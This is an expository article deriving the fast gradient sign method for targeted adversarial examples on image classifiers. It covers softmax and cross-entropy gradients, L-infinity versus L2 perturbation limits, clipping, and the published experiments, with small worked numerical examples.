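# The fast gradient sign method for targeted adversarial examples: its derivation and the choice of cross-entropy loss

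## Classifiers, logits and targeted adversarial examples

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters the input to a machine-learning classifier, usually an image, so that the classifier gives it a wrong label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The method shifts every number in the image up or down by the same small amount, using a single gradient computation to determine all the directions. In the targeted form, the attacker chooses beforehand which wrong label the classifier should give, such as "dog" for a picture of a chicken. The attacker must also choose a loss function, the quantity that the change should lower, and this is usually cross-entropy. Whether cross-entropy is a good choice depends on how a classifier gets from pixels to a label.

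### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a greyscale image and three per pixel for a colour one. Ordinary image files store each number as an integer from 0 to 255, and many programs divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked the photograph classifier Inception v3, which takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers per image.

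The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs and applies some simple non-linear function, and the weights are the numbers that training has set. The last layer produces one raw score for each class. This score is the logit, z_j for class j. It can be negative, and it has no fixed upper limit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

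p_j = exp(z_j) / sum_k exp(z_k)

*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an example that classifies a 2-by-2-pixel image as cat, chicken or dog. Each logit is a weighted sum of the four pixel values plus a constant. If the logits are 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, their exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which add up to about 13.09. Dividing each exponential by this total gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, so the classifier labels the image chicken.

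The exponential function is increasing, so the class with the largest logit always has the largest probability, and the softmax isn't needed to find the label. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The chicken logit is 1.2 higher than the cat logit, so chicken is exp(1.2), or about 3.3, times as probable as cat. Adding 5 to all three logits wouldn't change any of the probabilities, so raising the dog logit doesn't help an attacker if the chicken logit rises just as much.

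### Cross-entropy and log-sum-exp

Cross-entropy, in general, compares two probability distributions. When one of them puts all its weight on a single label y, every term but one drops out, and the loss is just minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y:

cross-entropy for label y = −log p_y

The cross-entropy loss is near zero when p_y, the probability the classifier assigns to y, is close to one, and it grows without limit as p_y goes to zero. For the small image above, the loss is about 0.37 if the label is chicken.

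Putting the softmax formula into this expression splits it in two. The logarithm undoes the exponential in the numerator, and the denominator becomes a term of its own:

−log p_y = LSE(z) − z_y, where LSE(z) = log sum_k exp(z_k)

LSE, short for log-sum-exp, behaves like a smooth version of the largest logit. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) shows that with n classes it is never below the largest logit and never more than log n above it. In the example it is log 13.09, or 2.57, and the largest logit is 2.2. The gap is largest when all the logits are equal and almost vanishes when one is much larger than the rest. If chicken's logit were 10 and the other two stayed the same, LSE would be about 10.0002. Its derivative with respect to each logit is that class's softmax probability, which makes the gradient of cross-entropy easy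 to write down.

In a targeted attack, the label in the formula is the target class t, the class the attacker wants, and every other class is a rival. The target cross-entropy is then L_t = LSE(z) − z_t, and the attacker changes the image to lower it. If the attacker wants the chicken classified as a dog, L_t starts at 2.57 − 0.3 = 2.27. (Dive into Deep Learning gives 2.30 because it rounds the probability to 0.10 before taking the logarithm.) Cat would be the easier target by this measure, since its L_t starts at 1.57.

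### The input gradient

Training also lowers a cross-entropy loss, but it does so by changing the weights. With the image and its correct label fixed, it computes the weight gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and adjusts the weights accordingly. An attacker leaves the trained network's weights fixed and computes the input gradient, which has one entry for each number in the image and measures how the loss would respond to a small change in that number.

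In the three-class example, suppose the weights that connect the first pixel to cat, chicken and dog are 1, −2 and 3. Making that pixel brighter by 0.01 moves the logits to 1.01, 2.18 and 0.33. The target cross-entropy for dog falls from 2.272 to 2.234, a drop of about 0.038 for a change of 0.01, so the gradient entry for this pixel is close to −3.9. The negative sign means that brightening the pixel lowers the loss, and the entry's size gives the rate at which the loss falls, at least for small changes. In a deep network this rate changes with the image, so the gradient describes the loss only near the image at which the attacker computed it.

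Backpropagation computes all the entries of the input gradient together, whereas nudging the pixel values one at a time would take 268,203 extra runs of Inception for one image. A forward pass computes the loss and keeps the intermediate results, and a backward pass then applies the chain rule from the loss down through the layers. In training, the backward pass collects the derivatives for the weights. To get the input gradient, it continues through the first layer to the pixels. *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), an official tutorial for the PyTorch software library, does this with one line that marks the image as needing a gradient and one call that runs the backward pass.

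In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the input gradient to see which parts of an image a class's logit depended on. They took the gradient of the logit with respect to the image, with the weights fixed, and pointed out that this needs only a single backward pass. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the resulting saliency map, in which the brightest pixels are those where a small change would alter the prediction most. Unlike FGSM, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry, a saliency map uses only its size.

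### What the attacker wants and knows

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong even though it is close to one the classifier gets right. Carlini and Wagner distinguish targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong class t, from untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong class. The two goals are the same when there are only two classes, but on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack has 999 acceptable outcomes and a targeted attack has one.

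The success rate of an untargeted attack is therefore of little use for predicting that of a targeted one, and vice versa. Inkawhich's version of FGSM is untargeted. It raises the loss on the correct label without specifying which wrong class the network should predict. It cut a small network's accuracy on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from 98.7% to 16.5% at the largest change tested. Accuracy counts a 7 misclassified as a 2 the same as a 7 misclassified as a 9, so an attacker who needed the 2 could not work out the chance of success from these figures.

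Targeted success rates also depend on how the experimenter picks t. Carlini and Wagner report results for three choices: a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class to target for each image, and the hardest. Some papers also use the word "adversarial" more loosely than others. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) applies it to every image that an attack method produces, but notes that none of the methods guarantees a wrong label.

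The derivation of FGSM assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the network's weights and architecture and can therefore compute the input gradient. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, but can still use gradient methods by training a substitute network and computing the adversarial example on that. This attack relies on transfer, the tendency of an example made for one model to fool another.

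### How close is close

"Close" needs a measure. FGSM uses the largest change to any single input value, which mathematicians call the L-infinity distance. If x is the original image and δ is the list of changes, an attack with a limit of ε (epsilon) must satisfy

|δ_i| ≤ ε for every input value i

The images that meet this condition form the L-infinity ball of radius ε around x. This ball is shaped like a box, because each value can vary independently from ε below its original to ε above it. The altered values must also stay within the valid pixel range. On the 0 to 255 scale with an ε of 8, a pixel at 100 can go anywhere from 92 to 108, but a pixel at 250 can only go from 242 to 255.

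The more familiar Euclidean distance, or L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and it ranks images differently. On a 0 to 1 scale, turning one greyscale pixel from black to white is a change of 1 by either measure. Shifting all 268,203 values of an Inception image by 0.031 is a change of 0.031 in L-infinity but about 16 in L2. An L-infinity limit can therefore rule out a large change to any one pixel while allowing a small change to every pixel. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which distance best matches human eyesight, and consider none of them perfect.

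A value of ε can't be interpreted without its scale, and the literature uses at least two. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) always gives ε on a scale of 0 to 255, while Carlini and Wagner and Inkawhich use 0 to 1. Dividing by 255 converts from the larger scale to the smaller, so an ε of 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. The smallest step that an 8-bit image can record is 1/255, or about 0.004. The ε of 0.3 at which the digit classifier fell to 16.5% is a change of 76.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is easily visible.

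Some networks rescale the pixels again before the first layer, which causes confusion about the size of ε. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrate their method with an ε of .007 on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. They explain that this number is on GoogLeNet's internal scale, where it corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, or one grey level. On the 0 to 1 scale, it would be nearly two grey levels. The digit classifier in Inkawhich's tutorial has a similar step, which subtracts an average from each pixel and divides by 0.3081. The program reverses this step before it adds the perturbation. Otherwise, an ε of 0.1 would change the actual pixels by about 0.031.

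### The search that came before

The targeted problem is older than FGSM. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image, in L2 distance, that would make the network output a label they had chosen while keeping every pixel in the valid range.

Stated like that, the problem is awkward for an optimiser. The label stays the same over a whole region of images and then jumps, which leaves no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition on the label with a loss that varies smoothly, and minimised a sum:

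c × (squared L2 distance from x to the altered image) + (loss for the chosen label at the altered image)

Cross-entropy is a common choice for that loss. The constant c sets how much weight the distance from the original image gets relative to the loss. If c is very large, the altered image stays so close to the original that it keeps its old label, and if c is very small, the label changes but the image moves further than necessary. The right value isn't known in advance, so the method tries a series of values and keeps the closest image that has the chosen label. For each value of c it runs L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that uses the last few gradients to estimate how the slope is changing and chooses better steps as a result. This version also keeps the pixels within their limits.

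The approach works reliably, but it is slow. Each step of each run needs at least one forward and one backward pass, and the whole search has to be repeated for every image. Carlini and Wagner later compared several losses using a similar search with a different optimiser. They tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps for each, which comes to 200,000 gradients for one adversarial example. Most runs were close to their final answer within 1,000 steps, but stopping there would still take 20,000 gradients per image.

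The amount of computation mattered to Goodfellow and colleagues because they wanted to train networks on adversarial examples as a defence. The weights change throughout training, so the examples have to be regenerated repeatedly, and running a full optimisation each time had kept earlier researchers from experimenting much. FGSM needs only one gradient per example, but it doesn't search for the smallest change. The attacker fixes ε at the start, takes a single step of that size, and only then finds out which label the classifier gives the image.

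## How one gradient gives a perturbation inside the L-infinity ball

With ε fixed in advance, the attacker only has to choose the direction of the step. Ideally the altered image would have the lowest loss of any image in the ball. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that means choosing δ to

minimise L(x + δ), subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every i

L can be any loss with a gradient, though in a targeted attack it is usually the target cross-entropy L_t. There is no general formula for the best δ when L comes from a deep network. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, point out that the untargeted version of the problem is difficult even for linear regression, because the attacker has to maximise a convex function. FGSM replaces the problem with an easier one whose solution has a formula.

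### The linear problem and its solution

Let g be the input gradient of L at the original image x. For small changes,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ, where g·δ = sum_i g_i δ_i

This is the first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the loss as linear near x. L(x) is fixed, so the attacker chooses δ to make g·δ as low as possible. We ignore the pixel range for now.

The sum has one term per input value, and the limit on δ_i doesn't depend on what happens to any other value. The problem therefore splits into separate choices, 268,203 of them for an Inception image, and each one is easy. If g_i is positive, raising the value raises the loss, so the best choice is δ_i = −ε. If g_i is negative, the best choice is δ_i = +ε. Either way the term comes to −ε|g_i|. Putting all the choices together gives

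δ = −ε sign(g)

and adding up the terms gives the drop in the loss that the approximation predicts:

predicted drop = ε × sum_i |g_i| = ε‖g‖_1

The sum of absolute values, ‖g‖_1, is the L1 norm of the gradient.

In the 2-by-2-pixel example, the gradient entry for the first pixel was about −3.9. Suppose the other three entries are 0.5, −0.02 and 1.2. With ε = 0.01, the attacker brightens the first and third pixels by 0.01 and darkens the second and fourth by 0.01. The absolute values of the entries sum to 5.62, so the predicted drop in the loss is 0.01 × 5.62, or about 0.056.

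The third pixel moves as far as the first, although it contributes 0.0002 to the drop and the first contributes 0.039. The L-infinity limit applies only to the largest change, so moving the third pixel doesn't reduce how far the others can move. The overall size of the gradient doesn't affect the image either. If every entry were a thousand times larger, the predicted drop would be too, but the altered image would be the same. Switching from one loss to another can therefore change the FGSM image only at pixels where their gradients have different signs or where just one of the two entries is zero.

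### Why an L2 limit gives a different step

An L2 limit works like a shared budget. Any change to a pixel with a small gradient uses up some of the total that could have gone to a pixel with a large one. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that g·δ can't go below −‖g‖_2 ‖δ‖_2, where ‖·‖_2 is the Euclidean length, and it reaches this value when δ points exactly opposite to g. The best step is then

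δ = −ε g/‖g‖_2

with a predicted drop of ε‖g‖_2. Each pixel now moves in proportion to its gradient entry.

The sign step in the four-pixel example has an L2 length of 0.02. An L2 step of the same length would change the four pixels by about 0.019, −0.002, 0.0001 and −0.006, with a predicted drop of 0.082. That is more than the sign step's 0.056, but the first pixel moves nearly twice the L-infinity limit of 0.01. Scaling the whole step down to meet the limit leaves a predicted drop of only 0.043.

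Lyu and colleagues derive one formula that covers both steps. For an attacker who wants to raise the loss under an Lp limit, the best change to the linear approximation is

δ_i = ε sign(g_i) × (|g_i| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

With p = 2 the exponent is 1, which gives the scaled gradient. As p goes to infinity the exponent goes to 0, so the bracket becomes 1 for every non-zero entry and only the sign remains. The predicted change is ε‖g‖_q for every p, which becomes ε‖g‖_1 when p is infinite. In optimisation, these rules are called steepest descent under different norms. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux, 2020) lists gradient descent under L2, sign descent under L-infinity, and a method that changes one coordinate at a time under L1.

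L2 and sign perturbations also look different. When Lyu and colleagues magnified their L2 perturbations of handwritten digits tenfold, they could see a 3 turning into an 8 and a 2 losing its bottom right corner to become a 7. The sign pattern that Goodfellow and colleagues computed for a classifier of 3s and 7s has no recognisable connection with either digit, probably because taking signs gives unimportant pixels the same weight as important ones.

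### The pixel range and zero gradients

The image must also stay within the valid range, which is usually ensured by computing x − ε sign(g) and then clipping, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The clipped image is still an exact solution of the linear problem, although in other problems clipping often makes a solution inexact.

Clipping is still optimal because the problem again splits up by pixel. The new value of pixel i must lie between max(0, x_i − ε) and min(1, x_i + ε). On that interval the linearized loss has constant slope g_i, so it is lowest at the bottom end if g_i is positive and at the top end if g_i is negative. Clipping the full step of ε gives exactly that end. For example, on the 0 to 255 scale with ε = 8, a pixel at 250 with a negative gradient entry steps up to 258 and is clipped to 255. It contributes 5|g_i| to the predicted drop instead of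 8|g_i|, and the missing 3 cannot be moved to another pixel because each pixel has its own limit.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* gives a single clipping formula for both limits, which for a proposed value X′ of a pixel that was originally X is

min{255, X + ε, max{0, X − ε, X′}}

Under an L1 limit, by contrast, clipping makes the step much weaker. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses an L1 limit of 12, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Without the pixel range, the best linear step would put all 12 units into the pixel with the largest gradient entry. No pixel can move by more than 1, so clipping would waste at least eleven twelfths of the budget. The best step within the pixel range moves pixels to the end of their range, in order of gradient size, until the budget runs out. Croce and Hein calculate that this usually changes more than 24 pixels in a random image.

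Where g_i is exactly 0, any value of δ_i within the limit solves the linear problem equally well. A lemma in *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) states this for the general case. Lyu and colleagues define sign(0) as 0, which leaves the pixel unchanged. The true gradient entry may be 0, for example if the network ignores a strip at the edge of the image, or it may be rounded to 0 because it is too small for the computer to represent. Rounding loses the entry's sign, so the attack leaves alone a pixel that it would otherwise have changed by the full amount allowed.

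### The sign of the step, and the algorithm

The untargeted attack raises the loss on the correct label y, while the targeted attack lowers the loss on the target t. This accounts for the different signs in the two rules:

untargeted: x′ = x + ε sign(gradient of the loss for y)

targeted: x′ = x − ε sign(gradient of the loss for t)

Replacing the true label with the target label in the formula without also changing the sign would push the image away from the target. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) presents both rules together and describes the targeted one as a single step of gradient descent on the loss for the target label.

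With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the targeted and untargeted rules produce the same image. Both losses depend only on the difference between the two logits, and one falls as the other rises, so their gradients point in opposite directions. The untargeted rule adds the sign of its gradient and the targeted rule subtracts the sign of its own, so both take the same step. With three or more classes the images generally differ, because an image can move away from "chicken" without moving towards "dog".

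The complete targeted attack is short:

1. Choose the target class t and a value of ε on the same scale as the pixels.
2. Run the image x through the network and compute the loss for t.
3. Run the backward pass to the pixels, with the weights fixed, to get g.
4. Set δ_i to −ε where g_i is positive, to +ε where it is negative, and to 0 where it is zero.
5. Add δ to x and clip the result to the valid pixel range.
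6. Run the altered image through the network and check whether t now has the largest logit.

The method stops after one attempt, even if the last step shows that the attack failed. If the pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and ε is also a whole number, the altered values are whole numbers too, so the attacker can save the image to an ordinary file without rounding.

### The second-order error

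The sign rule is the exact answer to the linear problem, so any shortfall comes from the difference between the real loss and its linear approximation. The next term of the Taylor series estimates this difference for a smooth loss. Write s for sign(g), and H for the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss for every pair of pixels. Before clipping, the step is −εs, and

L(x − εs) ≈ L(x) − ε‖g‖_1 + (ε²/2) × sum_i sum_j s_i H_ij s_j

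If the last term is positive, the loss falls by less than predicted and may even rise. The predicted drop is proportional to ε and the error term is proportional to ε², so doubling ε doubles the error relative to the prediction. The double sum includes every pair of pixels, so small amounts of curvature can add up across an image, as small gradient entries do.

In the three-class example, the linear approximation is almost exact when the first pixel brightens by 0.01. Brightening it by 0.3 gives a predicted drop in the loss of 1.16 and a true drop of 0.99. The logits in this example are linear in the pixels, so all the error comes from the curvature of the log-sum-exp.

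Balles and colleagues give a bound on the error of any sign step. It is at most (L_∞/2)ε², where L_∞ is a constant that measures how much the gradient can change, in L1 norm, for a given change to the input in L-infinity. The loss is therefore certain to fall if

ε < 2‖g‖_1 / L_∞

Curvature matters most when ε or L_∞ is large, or when the gradient is small. L_∞ tends to be large when the effect of changing one pixel depends heavily on the values of the others, since the Hessian then has many large off-diagonal entries. Balles and colleagues were studying the training of weights, but the inequality also holds for pixels. It isn't much use as a check before an attack, because the quantity behind L_∞ is NP-hard to compute even for a single known Hessian, so no efficient method is known for large cases.

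The Hessian at x can also miss part of the error. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones alone. The logits of such a network are piecewise linear: straight within each region of image space, with kinks where a unit switches on or off. If the step crosses a kink, the slope changes, and no second derivative at the starting point reveals this in advance. A more direct measure is the size of the gap itself:

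|L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ|

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses this gap to measure how linear the loss is around an image. It links the gap to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step adversarial examples suddenly loses its resistance to stronger attacks.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues use a single linear score, w·x, to explain why a change of 8 grey levels out of 255 can matter. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the step that raises the score most is ε sign(w), which adds ε‖w‖_1. For n inputs and weights with an average magnitude of m, this equals εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows with the size of the image, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

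For Inception's 268,203 inputs, with every weight of size 0.001 and ε = 8/255, the aligned step moves the score by

0.001 × (8/255) × 268,203 ≈ 8.4

If the score is the gap between two logits, a shift of 8.4 multiplies the ratio of the two classes' probabilities by more than 4,000. Each pixel contributes at most about 0.00003 to this shift.

Choosing the signs at random gives a very different result. Each pixel still contributes 0.00003, but about half of the contributions are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and the standard deviation is

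0.001 × (8/255) × √268,203 ≈ 0.016

The aligned step is stronger than random noise of the same L-infinity and L2 size by a factor of √n, here about 518. This is why a classifier can classify images with random noise well and still fail on an FGSM image.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether training on random noise would help against FGSM. After ordinary training, their handwritten-digit network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. It still misclassified 86.2% after training on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, and 90.4% when the noise was drawn uniformly from the range −ε to ε. Training a larger version on FGSM examples reduced the error to 17.9%.

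The εmn argument assumes that the average weight stays the same size as images get larger, but network designers normally make the initial weights smaller when a unit has more inputs, in proportion to 1/√n, to keep its output at a steady size. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) show that the effect of an aligned perturbation then grows with √n rather than n. They prove this for many kinds of network before training. To test it after training, they enlarged small photographs from 32 pixels per side to as many as 256 and trained a separate network for each size. The L1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √n, although this growth slowed and eventually stopped when they trained the networks more heavily against attacks. The weight of 0.001 in the example above is realistic by this standard,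 since 1/√n is about 0.002 for an Inception image.

### The experiments of 2014

FGSM involves no approximation error for logistic regression, a two-class classifier that computes a linear score and converts it into a probability. The loss is nonlinear in the score, but for a given label it either always rises or always falls as the score rises, so the step that changes the score most also changes the loss most. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% of the FGSM images with ε = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale. Because there are only two classes, almost every 3 was classified as a 7 and vice versa, so this was in effect a successful targeted attack as well.

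The exactness doesn't extend to softmax regression with ten classes, even though every logit is still linear in the pixels. Cross-entropy then depends on ten scores at once, and, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, one perturbation can't usually line up with the weights of every class. The method still worked very well as an untargeted attack, on this classifier and on deeper ones:

| Classifier | Images | ε | Error on FGSM images | Average confidence |
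|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% on mistakes |

Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so the network is piecewise linear, like a ReLU network. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The ε of 0.1 used for CIFAR-10 isn't on the 0 to 1 scale, because the experimenters first rescaled the pixels to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. An ε of 0.25 is a large change for a photograph, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the altered digits easily.

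The last row of the table also supports the linear explanation, because it shows that a network that is far from linear can be harder to fool. Each unit of an RBF (radial basis function) network responds strongly only to inputs near one particular point. This network made fewer mistakes on the perturbed images, and when it was wrong its confidence was very low. It was also a much weaker classifier, averaging only 60.6% confidence on unaltered images, so it shows that resistance is possible but doesn't offer a practical way to get it.

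The best-known example from the paper is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow and colleagues report that GoogLeNet classified the original as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered image as "gibbon" with 99.3%. It classified the pattern of signs alone as "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. The attack was untargeted, so "gibbon" was not a class they had chosen in advance.

### How linear the networks are

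From these results, Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, not because they are extremely non-linear, as others had proposed earlier. They also tracked the ten logits of a maxout network on a single image of a 4 as they varied ε. The logits changed along visibly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over wide ranges of ε.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later provided broader support by training convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 in several ways, attacking them with many small steps, and comparing the share of images that changed label with the average gradient size. One of these quantities almost determined the other, whichever training method they used. However, their ε was only 0.5% of the pixel range, or a little over one grey level. An ε of 8 grey levels is about six times as large, so the linear approximation may be less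 accurate.

In theoretical work, *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that most such networks behave almost linearly over large regions, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to networks with more layers. Both papers study networks with random weights and a single output, so their results don't account for competing classes and may not hold after training.

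*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) provides the main evidence against the linear explanation. It presents an algorithm that finds every kink of a piecewise-linear network along the line between two images. If the explanation were strictly true, an image and its FGSM version should lie in the same linear region. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the two lie in different regions, and that the networks were less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. This rules out the strict version of the explanation, but the first-order prediction could still be good, because a function can have many slight bends and keep roughly the same slope. The linear view seems more reliable for explaining why a small step has a large effect than for predicting where a step of 8 grey levels will end up.

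Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain in their MIT lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, that FGSM works only if the gradient at the image predicts how the network behaves in the surrounding area. They strongly discourage relying on it for either attack or defence, and recommend taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient each time.

### The one-step rule for a chosen class

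The main experiments of 2014 were untargeted, though an appendix to the paper did try single steps towards a chosen class, starting from random noise instead of a real image. Two years later, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio wrote down the targeted rule for ordinary images:

X_adv = X − ε sign(∇_X J(X, y_target))

Here X is the original image, ∇_X is the gradient with respect to its pixels, y_target is the chosen class, and J is cross-entropy. In the notation used so far, J(X, y_target) is L_t, and the formula is the same as x′ = x − ε sign(g). The three researchers derived it by looking for the change that would make the target class most probable, which means lowering J.

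"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" describes two ways of choosing the target. "Step l.l." uses the least likely class, which is the class the network gives the lowest probability on the original image, and "step rnd." uses a random class. The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack produces a striking mistake, such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane rather than as the wrong breed of dog.

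The targeted rule also solved a problem in adversarial training. A network trained on untargeted FGSM images could end up more accurate on those images than on the originals. The researchers called this effect label leaking. They thought it happened because the untargeted rule uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and the resulting pattern is simple enough for the network to learn to infer the label from it. The effect disappeared with attacks that don't use the correct label, and the researchers trained on "step l.l." images for their final experiments. The J in their formula was the cost function used to train the network, so the targeted attack used cross-entropy because training did.

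## Cross-entropy on the target class and its gradient in the logits

The gradient of the training loss combines the gradients of the individual logits, and how it combines them determines which pixels the attack brightens and which it darkens. Those changes determine whether the loss also suits a targeted attack.

### From the softmax to the input gradient

The target cross-entropy L_t is LSE(z) − z_t, and LSE(z) is log S, where S = sum_k exp(z_k). The derivative of log S is the derivative of S divided by S, and exp(z_j) is the only term in S that contains z_j. Therefore

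∂LSE/∂z_j = exp(z_j) / S = p_j

The gradient of log-sum-exp is the softmax, and Blanchard and colleagues introduce the softmax this way. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gets the same result by adding a small amount v_j to each logit. Each exponential then grows by a factor of about 1 + v_j, so their sum S grows by a factor of about 1 + sum_j p_j v_j. Its logarithm, LSE, therefore rises by about sum_j p_j v_j, the average change in the logits weighted by the probabilities. For the image that a classifier labels chicken with probability 0.69 and dog with probability 0.10, raising the chicken logit by 0.1 raises LSE by about 0.07, while raising the dog logit by the same amount raises it by about 0.01.

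The other term of the loss, −z_t, has a derivative of −1 for the target's logit and 0 for the rest. Adding the two parts gives

∂L_t/∂z_j = p_j for each rival j

∂L_t/∂z_t = p_t − 1

Both lines can be written as p − e_t, where e_t is a vector with 1 in the target's position and 0 elsewhere. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) takes more steps to derive this, differentiating the probability first. The derivative of p_t is p_t(1 − p_t) with respect to z_t and −p_t p_j with respect to a rival's logit z_j. Multiplying each by −1/p_t, the derivative of −log p_t, cancels the factor p_t and leaves p_t − 1 and p_j. Because of this cancellation, the gradient doesn't become tiny when the target's probability is tiny, at least in exact arithmetic.

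The chain rule then carries the result down to the pixels. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, split the input gradient of an attack into a logit gradient and a product with the Jacobian, a table whose row j is the input gradient of z_j. With p − e_t as the logit gradient, the product is

g = sum_j p_j ∇z_j − ∇z_t

where ∇z_j is the gradient of logit j with respect to the input values. The probabilities add up to 1, so ∇z_t equals sum_j p_j ∇z_t, and

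g = sum over rivals j of p_j ∇(z_j − z_t)

FGSM steps against the sign of g, which is meant to raise the target's logit and lower each rival's logit in proportion to that rival's current probability. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, derive this form for the pixels. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, derive it for the features entering the network's last layer, where each ∇z_j is the list of weights for class j.

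One backward pass computes the whole sum by propagating the vector p − e_t from the logits back to the pixels. The attacker therefore doesn't need to compute each logit's gradient separately, which on ImageNet would take 1,000 backward passes, one for each class.

### Weights that add up to zero

The entries of p − e_t sum to zero, because the target's entry is −(1 − p_t) and the other entries add up to 1 − p_t. *The Z-loss* (2016) interprets this as competition between the outputs, since if raising one logit lowers the loss, raising at least one other must increase it. The zero sum also means that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged.

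The same holds for pixels. If brightening a pixel raises every logit at the same rate, the pixel's entry in g is zero and FGSM leaves it alone, however strongly the logits respond. Only the movement of the target relative to its rivals counts, which is easier to see after taking out the common factor 1 − p_t:

g = (1 − p_t) × (sum over rivals j of q_j ∇z_j − ∇z_t), where q_j = p_j / (1 − p_t)

Here q_j is rival j's share of the probability that doesn't belong to the target. The shares add up to 1, so the bracket is the average of the rivals' logit gradients, weighted by q_j, minus the target's logit gradient. The factor in front affects only the size of g, so the bracket determines the signs. The shares depend only on the rivals' logits, because q_j equals exp(z_j) divided by the sum of the rivals' exponentials. For a given set of rival logits and logit gradients, FGSM therefore takes the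 same step whether the target starts with a probability of one in ten or one in a million.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that multiplying every logit by a positive constant changes cross-entropy and its gradient but not the classifier's labels. If two rival classes have logits of 4 and 1, the first has about 20 times the weight of the second in the gradient. Doubling all the logits raises this ratio to about 400, and halving them lowers it to about 4.5. Two classifiers that always agree on the label can therefore give different FGSM images, because one concentrates the weight on a single rival and the other spreads it out.

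### A worked example with four inputs

A small linear classifier with four inputs and three classes, A, B and T, shows how the weights work. The attacker wants T. The classifier currently outputs A, and each logit changes at a constant rate with each input:

| Class | Logit | Probability | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.936 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.047 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
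| T | 0 | 0.017 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The last four columns are the logit gradients. For the first input, A and B each rise 0.5 faster than T, so the entry of g is 0.936 × 0.5 + 0.047 × 0.5, or about 0.49. For the third, A rises 1 faster than T and B rises 1 slower, which gives 0.936 − 0.047, or about 0.89. The complete gradient is

g ≈ (0.49, −1.92, 0.89, 1.50)

and the targeted step has the opposite signs, (−, +, −, −).

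The attacker lowers the first and third inputs because raising them would raise A's logit more than T's. A step based on T's logit alone would raise both inputs. For the second and fourth inputs, the change that raises T's logit also lowers A's.

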